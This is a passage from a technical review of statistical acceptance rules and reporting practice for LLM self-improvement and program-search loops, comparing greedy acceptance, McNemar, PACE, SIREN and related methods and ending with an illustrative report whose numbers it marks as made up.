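A set of 16 instances rarely supplies that many wins. In the loops that Hu and Tang studied, a rewrite changed the outcome on roughly 3% to 20% of instances, which is between half an instance and three instances out of 16. Even a candidate that never loses needs an enormous advantage to pass:

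| True gain, with no losses | Chance of passing McNemar on 16 instances | Chance of passing PACE on 16 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20% | 0.7% |
| 30 points | 55% | 7% |
| 50 points | 96% | 60% |

### What the guarantee covers

PACE's 5% limit applies to one candidate that was fixed before the evaluator opened fresh instances. Shawn says explicitly that it doesn't apply to a whole run. If 20 useless candidates each had a 5% chance of being accepted, the loop would accept at least one of them 64% of the time, even with fresh instances for every test. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee no longer holds if the loop picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses instances from round to round. Most search loops do both. The same objections apply to McNemar's test.

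Some acceptance rules give a guarantee for a whole run, but they require large measured gains or much more data. *SGM* (2025) divides one error budget over all rounds, which limits the chance of accepting any change that brings no improvement. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, give a formula that applies when a data set is reused and the only information released from it is whether each candidate was accepted. Suppose the cluster operator tests one candidate in each of 20 rounds and allows at most five acceptances. To be 95% sure that every accepted change is a real improvement, the loop would have to require a measured gain of about 48 points on 200 workloads, or 9.5 points on 5,000.

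### Confirmation, priors and fresh data

Select-then-confirm splits the design set in two. The loop picks the best candidate on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other. The luck that helped the candidate win on the first half doesn't affect the second comparison, at least the first time the loop uses that half. But any higher score is still enough to pass, so a candidate that is only as good as the incumbent passes almost half the time when ties are rare. Each decision also uses only half the data.

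A Bayesian threshold uses a prior, which describes how large the effects of proposed changes usually are. Suppose true effects have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measured gain has an independent error with standard error e. The best estimate of a candidate's true effect is positive only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ × e²/s²

If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 3 points, s is also 3 points, and the two versions differ on 10% of workloads, then the threshold is 1.7 points with 200 workloads and 21 points with 16. A significance test, by contrast, requires the same number of standard errors whether most proposals are good or bad.

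Hu and Tang estimated the prior from pilot runs in which they also scored every candidate on a large extra set. They used separate priors for the first rewrite of a crude prompt, which often helps, and for later rewrites, which mostly hurt. With a prior from a different task, the rule still avoided greedy acceptance's losses on small sets, but it was no better than McNemar's test.

Drawing fresh data each round removes the effects of reuse, but it needs a lot of data. If the operator spread 600 design workloads over 20 rounds, each comparison would have 30 workloads and a standard error of 5.8 points, compared with 1.3 points on all 600. Fresh data also doesn't make greedy acceptance stricter. In Hu and Tang's small comparison of the two, described earlier, the loops with fresh data accepted twice as many changes and gained less.

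Hamm and Zhang tested fresh data together with a margin, which is a minimum measured gain. Their tasks came from a program that generates as many instances as needed. A small language model revised a prompt that was already strong, and each decision used 300 fresh instances. The table covers ten runs of 100 decisions for each rule.

| Margin | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes with no real gain | Runs in which accuracy fell by over 2 points | Average real gain |
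|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 54 of 120 | 7 of 10 | 3.7 points |
| 1 standard error | 3.9 | 9 of 39 | 0 of 10 | 3.4 points |
| 2 standard errors | 1.2 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 10 | 1.3 points |

A margin of one standard error removed most of the useless changes at no measurable cost. Doubling it gave up most of the gain.

### PACE with a planted improvement

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that solved school maths problems while a separate model proposed edits to their prompt. The loop reused the same 40 design instances every round. Shawn kept another 120 instances for an audit that never influenced a decision. Shawn counted an accepted change as false if it brought no gain on the audit instances.

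In the main experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was one large improvement among many doubtful edits. Shawn ran each rule five times per model.

| Model | Rule | Changes accepted per run | False | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
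| 3 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

PACE found the planted improvement every time and accepted nothing else. Shawn acknowledges that its 20-point advantage on the larger model is within the variation between runs, because greedy acceptance had a standard deviation of 30 points there. The result of zero false changes out of five per model also comes from a small sample. Even with a true rate of 45%, it could occur one time in 20. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of instances did just as well, so the betting game's advantage here was that it stopped early and used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

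When Shawn planted a milder flaw that lowered the score by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful.

In a third experiment, no large gain was available, and the models answered with some randomness, which made the scores noisier. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit classed 72% to 100% of them as false. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. The weakest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance, but the two larger models had no clear loss.

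### Whole runs without a planted improvement

Hu and Tang's pre-registered study instead tested which rule leads to the best final program. It compared greedy acceptance with McNemar's test, select-then-confirm and a Bayesian threshold, in the same four settings and with eight runs per setting as before. The table shows the total number of accepted changes over all 32 runs and the average real gain over the four settings.

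| Rule | Accepted, 16 instances | Of these, harmful | Real gain, 16 instances | Accepted, 64 instances | Of these, harmful | Real gain, 64 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.1 points | 111 | 34 | 9.3 points |
| McNemar | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 28 | 5 | 7.7 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.5 | 60 | 16 | 8.6 |
| Bayesian threshold | 50 | 15 | 5.0 | 82 | 25 | 8.1 |

No stricter rule beat greedy acceptance on average. With 16 instances, McNemar's test accepted three changes in 640 rounds. It scored 7.4 points below greedy acceptance on the question-sorting task TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +1. The Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points below, with an interval from −4.3 to +0.1. It did worst on the maths task, where its prior came from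 a single pilot run. These intervals are consistent with a small average benefit, but not a large one.

The same rules had looked better when Hu and Tang tested them on isolated decisions with fresh data. On 16 instances, the average greedy decision lowered real accuracy by about half a point, while the average Bayesian decision raised it by about 0.3 points. PACE raised it by only 0.02 because it accepted almost nothing. Extra strictness brought no further benefit in whole runs, possibly because of lock-in, which doesn't occur in isolated decisions on fresh data.

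### Why the studies disagree

PACE was not among the rules in the pre-registered comparison, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. They also differ in the size of the available gains. A candidate that gains 57 points and never loses needs about 14 instances, on average, to get its eight wins. A heuristic that wins on 7.5% of workloads and loses on 2.5% is a worthwhile 5 points better, but PACE would typically need about 230 workloads to accept it. On TREC, greedy loops with 256 instances gained 20 to 24 points by accepting about six changes per run, and a rule that detects only very large effects would miss most of those changes.

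The number of instances matters for the same reason. In Hu and Tang's study, raising it from 16 to 64 shrank McNemar's average deficit from about 5 points to 1.6. The outcome measured also matters, because Shawn's main result is the share of accepted changes that were false, and a rule can score perfectly on that measure by accepting no changes.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested PACE over whole runs with no planted gain. The experiments used 200 validation instances, 300 test instances and 30 rounds, on three benchmarks with two models each. PACE beat greedy acceptance by 2 to 6 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and lost by 2 to 7 points on the other two. On average, PACE gained 22.4 points and greedy acceptance gained 23.6. About 46% of the changes accepted by greedy acceptance brought no improvement, compared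 with about 1% of those accepted by PACE. Of two versions of SGM, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes across all its runs.

Gao and colleagues' own rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are seriously harmful. Its average gain of 24.8 points was the highest, but with five runs per setting, its lead over greedy acceptance could easily be due to chance. The formal guarantee is loose because, with their settings, it allows up to 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more. It also assumes that the bias from reusing data stays within a limit that nobody has measured.

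*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a stricter rule can improve the final program. Its agents edit a document of instructions and skills, and its rule combines a paired significance test with a limit on how many already solved instances a change may break. This rule beat greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models, by 8.7 points on average. A version that compared wins and losses without the significance test achieved 6.2 of those points, so most of the benefit came from protecting instances that were already solved.

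This result is hard to dismiss, but Wang, Xia and colleagues report only one score per combination, without error bars, and they tuned SAGE's thresholds on held-out data. The greedy loops were also unusually harmful. On one benchmark of office documents, the changes they accepted broke 39% to 46% of the instances the agent had already solved. A strict rule helps more when harmful changes are that common.

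### Choosing a rule

Reducing spurious changes is useful even when final accuracy stays the same. If people have to review every change, or every accepted version goes straight into use, a loop that makes one useful edit is better than one that makes 15 doubtful ones. Users can also be harmed by a fault that the search later fixes. In another experiment by Hamm and Zhang, with six kinds of task, accuracy on one kind fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some stage in 13 of 30 runs that checked only the average, though none of the final prompts still had the fault. Comparing accuracy on every kind with its starting level prevented such losses in all 15 runs, but the average gain was 6 points lower than with greedy acceptance.

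If only the final program matters and the design set is small, the evidence favours greedy acceptance, preferably with more instances added to the set. With a few hundred instances, requiring an improvement of about one standard error is a reasonable compromise.

None of these rules makes the design score fit to publish. With 16 instances, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by an average of 13 points under select-then-confirm and 16 under the Bayesian threshold, compared with 17 under greedy acceptance. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) separates two parts of this error. Judging each candidate by the lower end of its confidence interval can remove the part that comes from choosing a candidate that scored well by chance. Measuring the part that affects every candidate requires instances that the acceptance rule never uses, which the reporting set provides.

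## What to report once the search is over

A clean reporting set shows how well one frozen program works, but not how well the search would do if someone ran it again, because another run would return a different program. These two claims need different evidence, but researchers often blur them when they publish results.

### One program or the whole procedure

A claim about the search needs its average result over repeated runs. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues define this average as

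θ(B) = E[μ(W, a(B, D))]

Here a(B, D) is the program that a search with budget B returns from design data D, and μ(W, a) is the expected score of program a on a new instance W. The average covers new instances, new design data and the search's random choices. A single run has only one design set and one sequence of random choices, so its reporting score averages only over instances.

A confidence interval computed over test instances has the same gap, because it leaves out variation between search runs. Suppose two search methods are equally good on average, but the true accuracy of the program each returns varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points. The operator runs each method once and compares the two programs on 200 shared workloads, where they disagree on 20%. The measured difference has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the operator will call any difference above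 6.2 points significant. But the difference between the two programs' true accuracies has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The operator will therefore find a "significant" difference between equally good methods 34% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Adding workloads makes this worse. The rate rises to 63% with 1,000 workloads, because the test gets better at detecting a real difference between the two programs, and that difference is weak evidence about the methods. The remedy is to run each method more times. With five runs of each, the part of the standard error that comes from variation between runs falls from 5.7 points to 2.5.

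Results can vary widely between runs of the same search method. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, eight greedy loops with 16 design instances each gained an average of 13.7 points on the question-sorting task TREC, with a standard error of 2.9. That implies a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs, far more than the 1.5 to 2 points of error in each held-out measurement. With 256 design instances, the standard deviation was about 2 points. Each run had its own design instances, so part of the variation came from differences between those instances.

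Yang and Shi made ten runs on the banking task. The final prompts named between 0 and 11 of the 12 categories, and two runs never improved on a starting score of zero. A paper reporting only one of these runs could have presented the method as a success or a complete failure, depending on which one.

Claims about new tasks need an even wider interval. Yang and Shi report an average gain of 24 points from editing the best candidate so far. The 95% interval for that gain is 22 to 25 points when they resample only the runs, and 10 to 36 points when they also resample the tasks.

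### Averaging over many splits

Zhang and colleagues propose a reporting method called SIREN for use after a search has ended. It needs a frozen shortlist of K programs and a pool of instances that the search did not use. It then works as follows:

1. Randomly split the pool into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Score every program on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.
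3. Score every program on the held-out half, and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

If S is a program's score on the scoring half of split r and T is its score on the held-out half, the weights and the estimate are

q_rk = exp(S_rk/τ) / Σ_j exp(S_rj/τ)

estimate = (1/R) × Σ_r Σ_k q_rk T_rk

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scorers, and R is the number of splits. Each split uses separate instances to set the weights and to measure the result, but an instance used for one purpose in one split can be used for the other in another split. The cluster operator could therefore pool the 200 selection workloads and the 200 reporting workloads instead of giving each set one role.

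SIREN computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap over instances. An instance affects the estimate directly when it is in the held-out half, and through the weights when it is in the scoring half. SIREN adds the two effects for each instance, multiplies each total by a random normal draw, and uses the spread over 2,000 repetitions as the uncertainty. This requires no new searches, but the interval therefore treats the completed search and its shortlist as given. Like any other interval over instances, it leaves out variation between runs.

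Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They used random search and the prompt optimisation toolkit DSPy on each subject, with 11 models and four budgets, giving 176 combinations. The table compares three ways of reporting the result. Each figure is the average difference, in percentage points, from a common reference value.

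| Subject and search | Top score on the whole pool | Repeated splits, keeping the top scorer | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

In 167 of the 176 combinations, SIREN matched the same reference on whether tuning had improved on the default prompt. The top score on the pool matched it in only 109.

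### What SIREN's default measures

These results make SIREN look better than it should, because the common reference is the average score of SIREN's weighted mixture of programs. At the default temperature of 1, that mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist, since accuracies lie between 0 and 1 and no program can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. If two programs score 70% and 60%, their weights are about 0.52 and 0.48, and the estimate is 65.2%, close to the plain average of 65% and well below the better program's 70%. With one program at 70% and nine at 60%, the estimate is 61.1%.

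Formally, SIREN estimates the result of drawing one program at random according to the weights, which few operators would do. An operator who deploys the best heuristic and publishes SIREN's estimate would therefore be reporting a figure for something other than the deployed program.

The table's middle column helps separate this mismatch from real inflation. Repeated splitting with the top scorer never measures a program on the instances used to select it, yet its results are still up to 2.25 points above the reference. Most of that difference is the real advantage of a good program over an average one. The top score on the pool is another 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. This gap is probably an upper estimate of the top score's inflation, because repeated splitting selects programs using half the data and so tends to select slightly worse ones.

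Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target. The average errors were then almost the same, at 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both methods were correct on 165 of the 176 combinations. But this comparison treats the observed questions as the entire population, so it counts a program's luck on those questions as real ability and can't show how far the top score would fall on new ones.

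The clearest evidence for SIREN comes from a simulation with 50 equally good programs and 500 instances, where the true value is the same whatever weights are chosen. The top score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its conventional 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval.

The weights should match what the operator will do. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 gives almost all the weight to the 70% program in the example above, but SIREN's theory requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. In another simulation with near-ties, 95% intervals for a strict choice of the top scorer contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for smooth weights. If the operator plans to deploy the top scorer and can spare a reporting set, it is simpler to score that program once on that set.

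SIREN can't replace repeated searches either. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran a search ten times, using two random seeds for each of five design samples. SIREN's estimate from one run was 34.96%, close to the 35.20% average accuracy of the programs returned by the ten runs. However, the 95% interval for the underlying difference ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, too wide to show that one run is enough. They calculated this interval by resampling design samples, seeds and test instances together, which is a good model for anyone making claims about a procedure.

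### A cheap audit of the reported gain

Many loops log only their gain on the design set. Hu and Tang tested correcting this by scoring the starting version and the current version on 64 instances the loop has never used. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 design instances, 20 rounds and four candidates per round would normally use.

The audit removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is a large improvement for an audit of only 64 instances, but 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains people want to measure. By the formula for paired comparisons, an error of that size implies that the two versions disagreed on about 20% of instances, so reducing it to 2 points would take roughly 500 instances. An audit of 64 can show that a reported gain of 25 points is really zero, but it can't reliably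 tell a real gain of 3 points from no gain.

Hu and Tang also tried a correction that needs no new data. They multiplied each accepted gain by the loop's own estimate of its reliability ratio, the share of a candidate's measured lead that is real. Across 151 runs, this removed most of the average overstatement, but averages for individual settings were still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points. The correction can't remove an error that all the candidates share.

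### A better program does not prove that the search helped

If the operator's evolved heuristic beats the original on a clean reporting set, the gain is real, but the evolutionary loop may not be the cause. A thousand programs written independently from the task description might have included one just as good. To show that the loop helped, the operator has to run a simpler method with the same budget and measure both results on the same reporting set.

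Wang, Zhu and colleagues made this comparison for agent scaffolds, which they call harnesses, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026). They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with a budget of five attempts per task. The table gives averages over three models and two runs, with all test results hidden from the agents.

| Use of the budget | Tasks solved |
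|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% |
| Five independent attempts, from which the model picks one | 72.3% |
| One attempt, revised repeatedly | 69.3% |
| A scaffold evolved across all the tasks | 67.4% |
| A scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% |

The agents did better when they could use the tasks' unit tests. At least one of five attempts passed on 82.0% of tasks with independent sampling and on 87.1% with repeated revision. Scaffold evolution reached 79.0% over its five attempts. In a single attempt, the evolved scaffold solved 69.7% of tasks and the original solved 67.6%, a difference that could easily be chance on 89 tasks. Most of the apparent benefit of scaffold evolution therefore came from having several attempts.

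In principle, anyone can reuse an evolved scaffold on new tasks without another search, whereas independent sampling needs five attempts every time. This comparison misses that advantage, but the advantage depends on the scaffold working on tasks it did not evolve on, and Wang and colleagues found limited generalisation to held-out tasks. Evolution did help on long games, where agents get detailed feedback and have to adapt to unfamiliar rules. With matched budgets, evolving a scaffold for each game beat repeated revision with a fixed scaffold by a relative 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on the games in EdgeBench.

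Yang and Shi also found that the loop did better under the same limit on evaluations. Its advantage was 24 points, with ten runs per condition, but most of their tasks had hidden rules that only the feedback revealed. On two public benchmarks the advantage was 8.8 points, and nearly all of it came from the banking task.

A report should state the number of candidates, the tokens and the computing time separately, because budgets that are equal in one unit can be unequal in another. Huang and colleagues limited GPU time to one hour in their comparison, including failed jobs and evaluations, but did not equalise the language model tokens. Yang and Shi gave GEPA and their simpler loop the same limit on calls to the model that performs the task, but GEPA typically used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

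### Rankings that change with the number of runs

Even a comparison with equal budgets can depend on how each method divides its budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary strategies 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. They then calculated the best score an operator could expect from any smaller number of runs. If n logged runs have scores M₁ to Mₙ, sorted from lowest to highest, the expected best of k randomly chosen runs is

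Σ_i M_i × (i − 1 choose k − 1) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the probability that run i is the best of the k chosen. The calculation needs no extra searches, and repeating it at each iteration gives a score for every combination of runs and iterations.

On Cloudcast, where the goal is to find a cheap way to send data to several cloud regions, the ranking changed with the number of runs. A higher score is better.

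| Strategy | Expected score from one run | Best score from 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

Someone who can do only one run should choose AdaEvolve, while someone who can do 40 might prefer EvoX. The leader also changed on one of the two mathematical tasks.

The right-hand column is less certain than the left. Each single-run figure is an average over 40 runs, but 1.82 is just the best result observed, since there is only one way to choose 40 runs out of 40. One lucky run may explain EvoX's lead. Oved and colleagues recognise this problem and also plot their curves without the best runs. On a transaction-scheduling task, the highest score came from an evaluator fault like those described earlier.

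The paper also advises tuning the number of iterations for each method and task. On PRISM, which schedules language model requests, the best use of 800 candidates was four runs of 196 iterations for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 for OpenEvolve. But the choice hardly affects the score. With full-length runs, EvoX's expected score rises only from 26.254 with one run to 26.256 with 40, and OpenEvolve's from 26.240 to 26.256. A report should give the scores alongside the recommended split, so readers can see whether the choice matters.

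On a task with an exact objective, the operator can publish the best of 40 runs, along with the number of runs, but if programs were scored on sampled data, the chosen program needs to be scored again on data the search did not use.

### What published studies usually leave out

Few studies include these comparisons. In Yang and Shi's audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, none compared its search with an equal-budget random search or with one that always restarted from the original program. None reported how much results on an untouched test set varied between searches. Hu and Tang cite a broader audit by Arce, also from 2026, which found that 41 papers on self-improving agents commonly omitted controls needed for valid conclusions.

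*DualEvolve* (November 2026), a paper on evolving recommender systems, shows how easily readers could misread a significance test. It compares search frameworks on 16 combinations of dataset and base method, with a 12-hour limit on each search. The main results come from one search per framework and combination. The significance tests use three training runs of the selected program, so they measure variation between training runs, not between searches. *DualEvolve* examines variation between searches separately, with three searches per framework on three of the 16 combinations. Many papers could adopt this compromise, as long as they don't present the significance tests as evidence about the search method.

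### Testing whether the feedback was necessary

Some papers make the stronger claim that an agent discovered something through its experiments. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a test called the Discovery Certification Protocol, which has three stages:

1. The result must beat a baseline by a useful margin on sealed data.
2. Fresh agents get the same model, budget, starting information and web pages, but no history from the original run and no new measurements. If any of them matches the result by any valid method, the discovery claim fails.
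3. In an optional stage, pairs of agents continue from the same point, one with real feedback and the other with uninformative messages. The difference estimates how much the feedback helped.

If none of n fresh agents succeeds, the chance that another would succeed is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

1 − α^(1/n)

In two audits based on real data, none of 96 agents matched the original result, so the chance that a fresh agent would match it is at most 4.7%, with 99% confidence. Ninety-six attempts can still miss a rare route. If each agent had a 1% chance of success, all 96 would fail 38% of the time.

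The optional stage also shows how reliably the search procedure produces a program as good as the original. When fresh agents received real measurements, only 9 of 30 reached the original result in one audit and 16 of 30 in the other. The original results were valid, but repeating the search would often have produced a worse result.

The protocol is promising, but these audits are an easy test of it. In both tasks, the agent filled in a table of 16 values. Two were public, and the agent got eight more from its measurements. The fresh agents in stage 2 had to guess 14 of the 16, so their failure is unsurprising. Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates. The test of whether feedback helped was inconclusive in both audits.

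Repeating a whole search 96 times would be too expensive for many operators. Twenty attempts that all failed would still be informative, because they would put the upper limit on the success rate at 14% with 95% confidence. An operator who claims only that a heuristic works well doesn't need this test.

### A completed report for the cluster operator

The cluster operator has 1,000 workloads, split 600/200/200, and plans five evolutionary searches. For comparison, the operator also plans five runs of independent sampling, in which the model writes the same number of heuristics without seeing any scores. From each run, the operator takes the two heuristics with the highest design scores, scores them on the selection set, and keeps the better one. The winner is the evolved heuristic with the highest selection score.

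The operator freezes the ten remaining heuristics and best fit, the usual packing rule, then scores all 11 on the reporting set. One of the other evolved heuristics scores 72.0%, one percentage point above the winner. The operator still publishes 71.0% as the main result, because switching would mean choosing a heuristic by its score on the reporting set. The numbers in the table are made up.

| Entry | Result | What it tells the reader |
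|---|---|---|
| Winner's design score, 600 workloads | 81.0% | how the search ranked it, not how it will perform |
| Winner's selection score, 200 workloads | 76.0%, the highest of 10 | why the operator chose it |
| Winner's reporting score, 200 workloads | 71.0% (95% interval 64.7% to 77.3%) | the accuracy to expect on new workloads |
| Best fit on the same 200 workloads | 66.0% | the baseline |
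| Winner's gain over best fit | 5.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 9.3), from 15 wins and 5 losses | this heuristic probably beats best fit |
| Reporting scores of the five evolutionary runs | 71.0%, 68.5%, 72.0%, 66.5%, 70.0%; mean 69.6%, standard deviation 2.2 points | what another run might produce |
| Reporting scores of the five sampling runs | 68.0%, 66.5%, 70.0%, 69.0%, 67.5%; mean 68.2%, standard deviation 1.4 points | what the same budget achieves without evolution |
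| Average gain of evolution over sampling | 1.4 points (95% interval over runs −1.3 to 4.1) | too uncertain to claim that evolution helped |
| Number of candidates | 1,000 per run, 10,000 in total | how much searching preceded the result |
| Other costs per run | about 5 million model tokens and 40 processor-hours for both methods | whether the comparison was fair |
| Times the reporting set was opened | once, for 11 frozen programs | no reporting score influenced a program or a choice |
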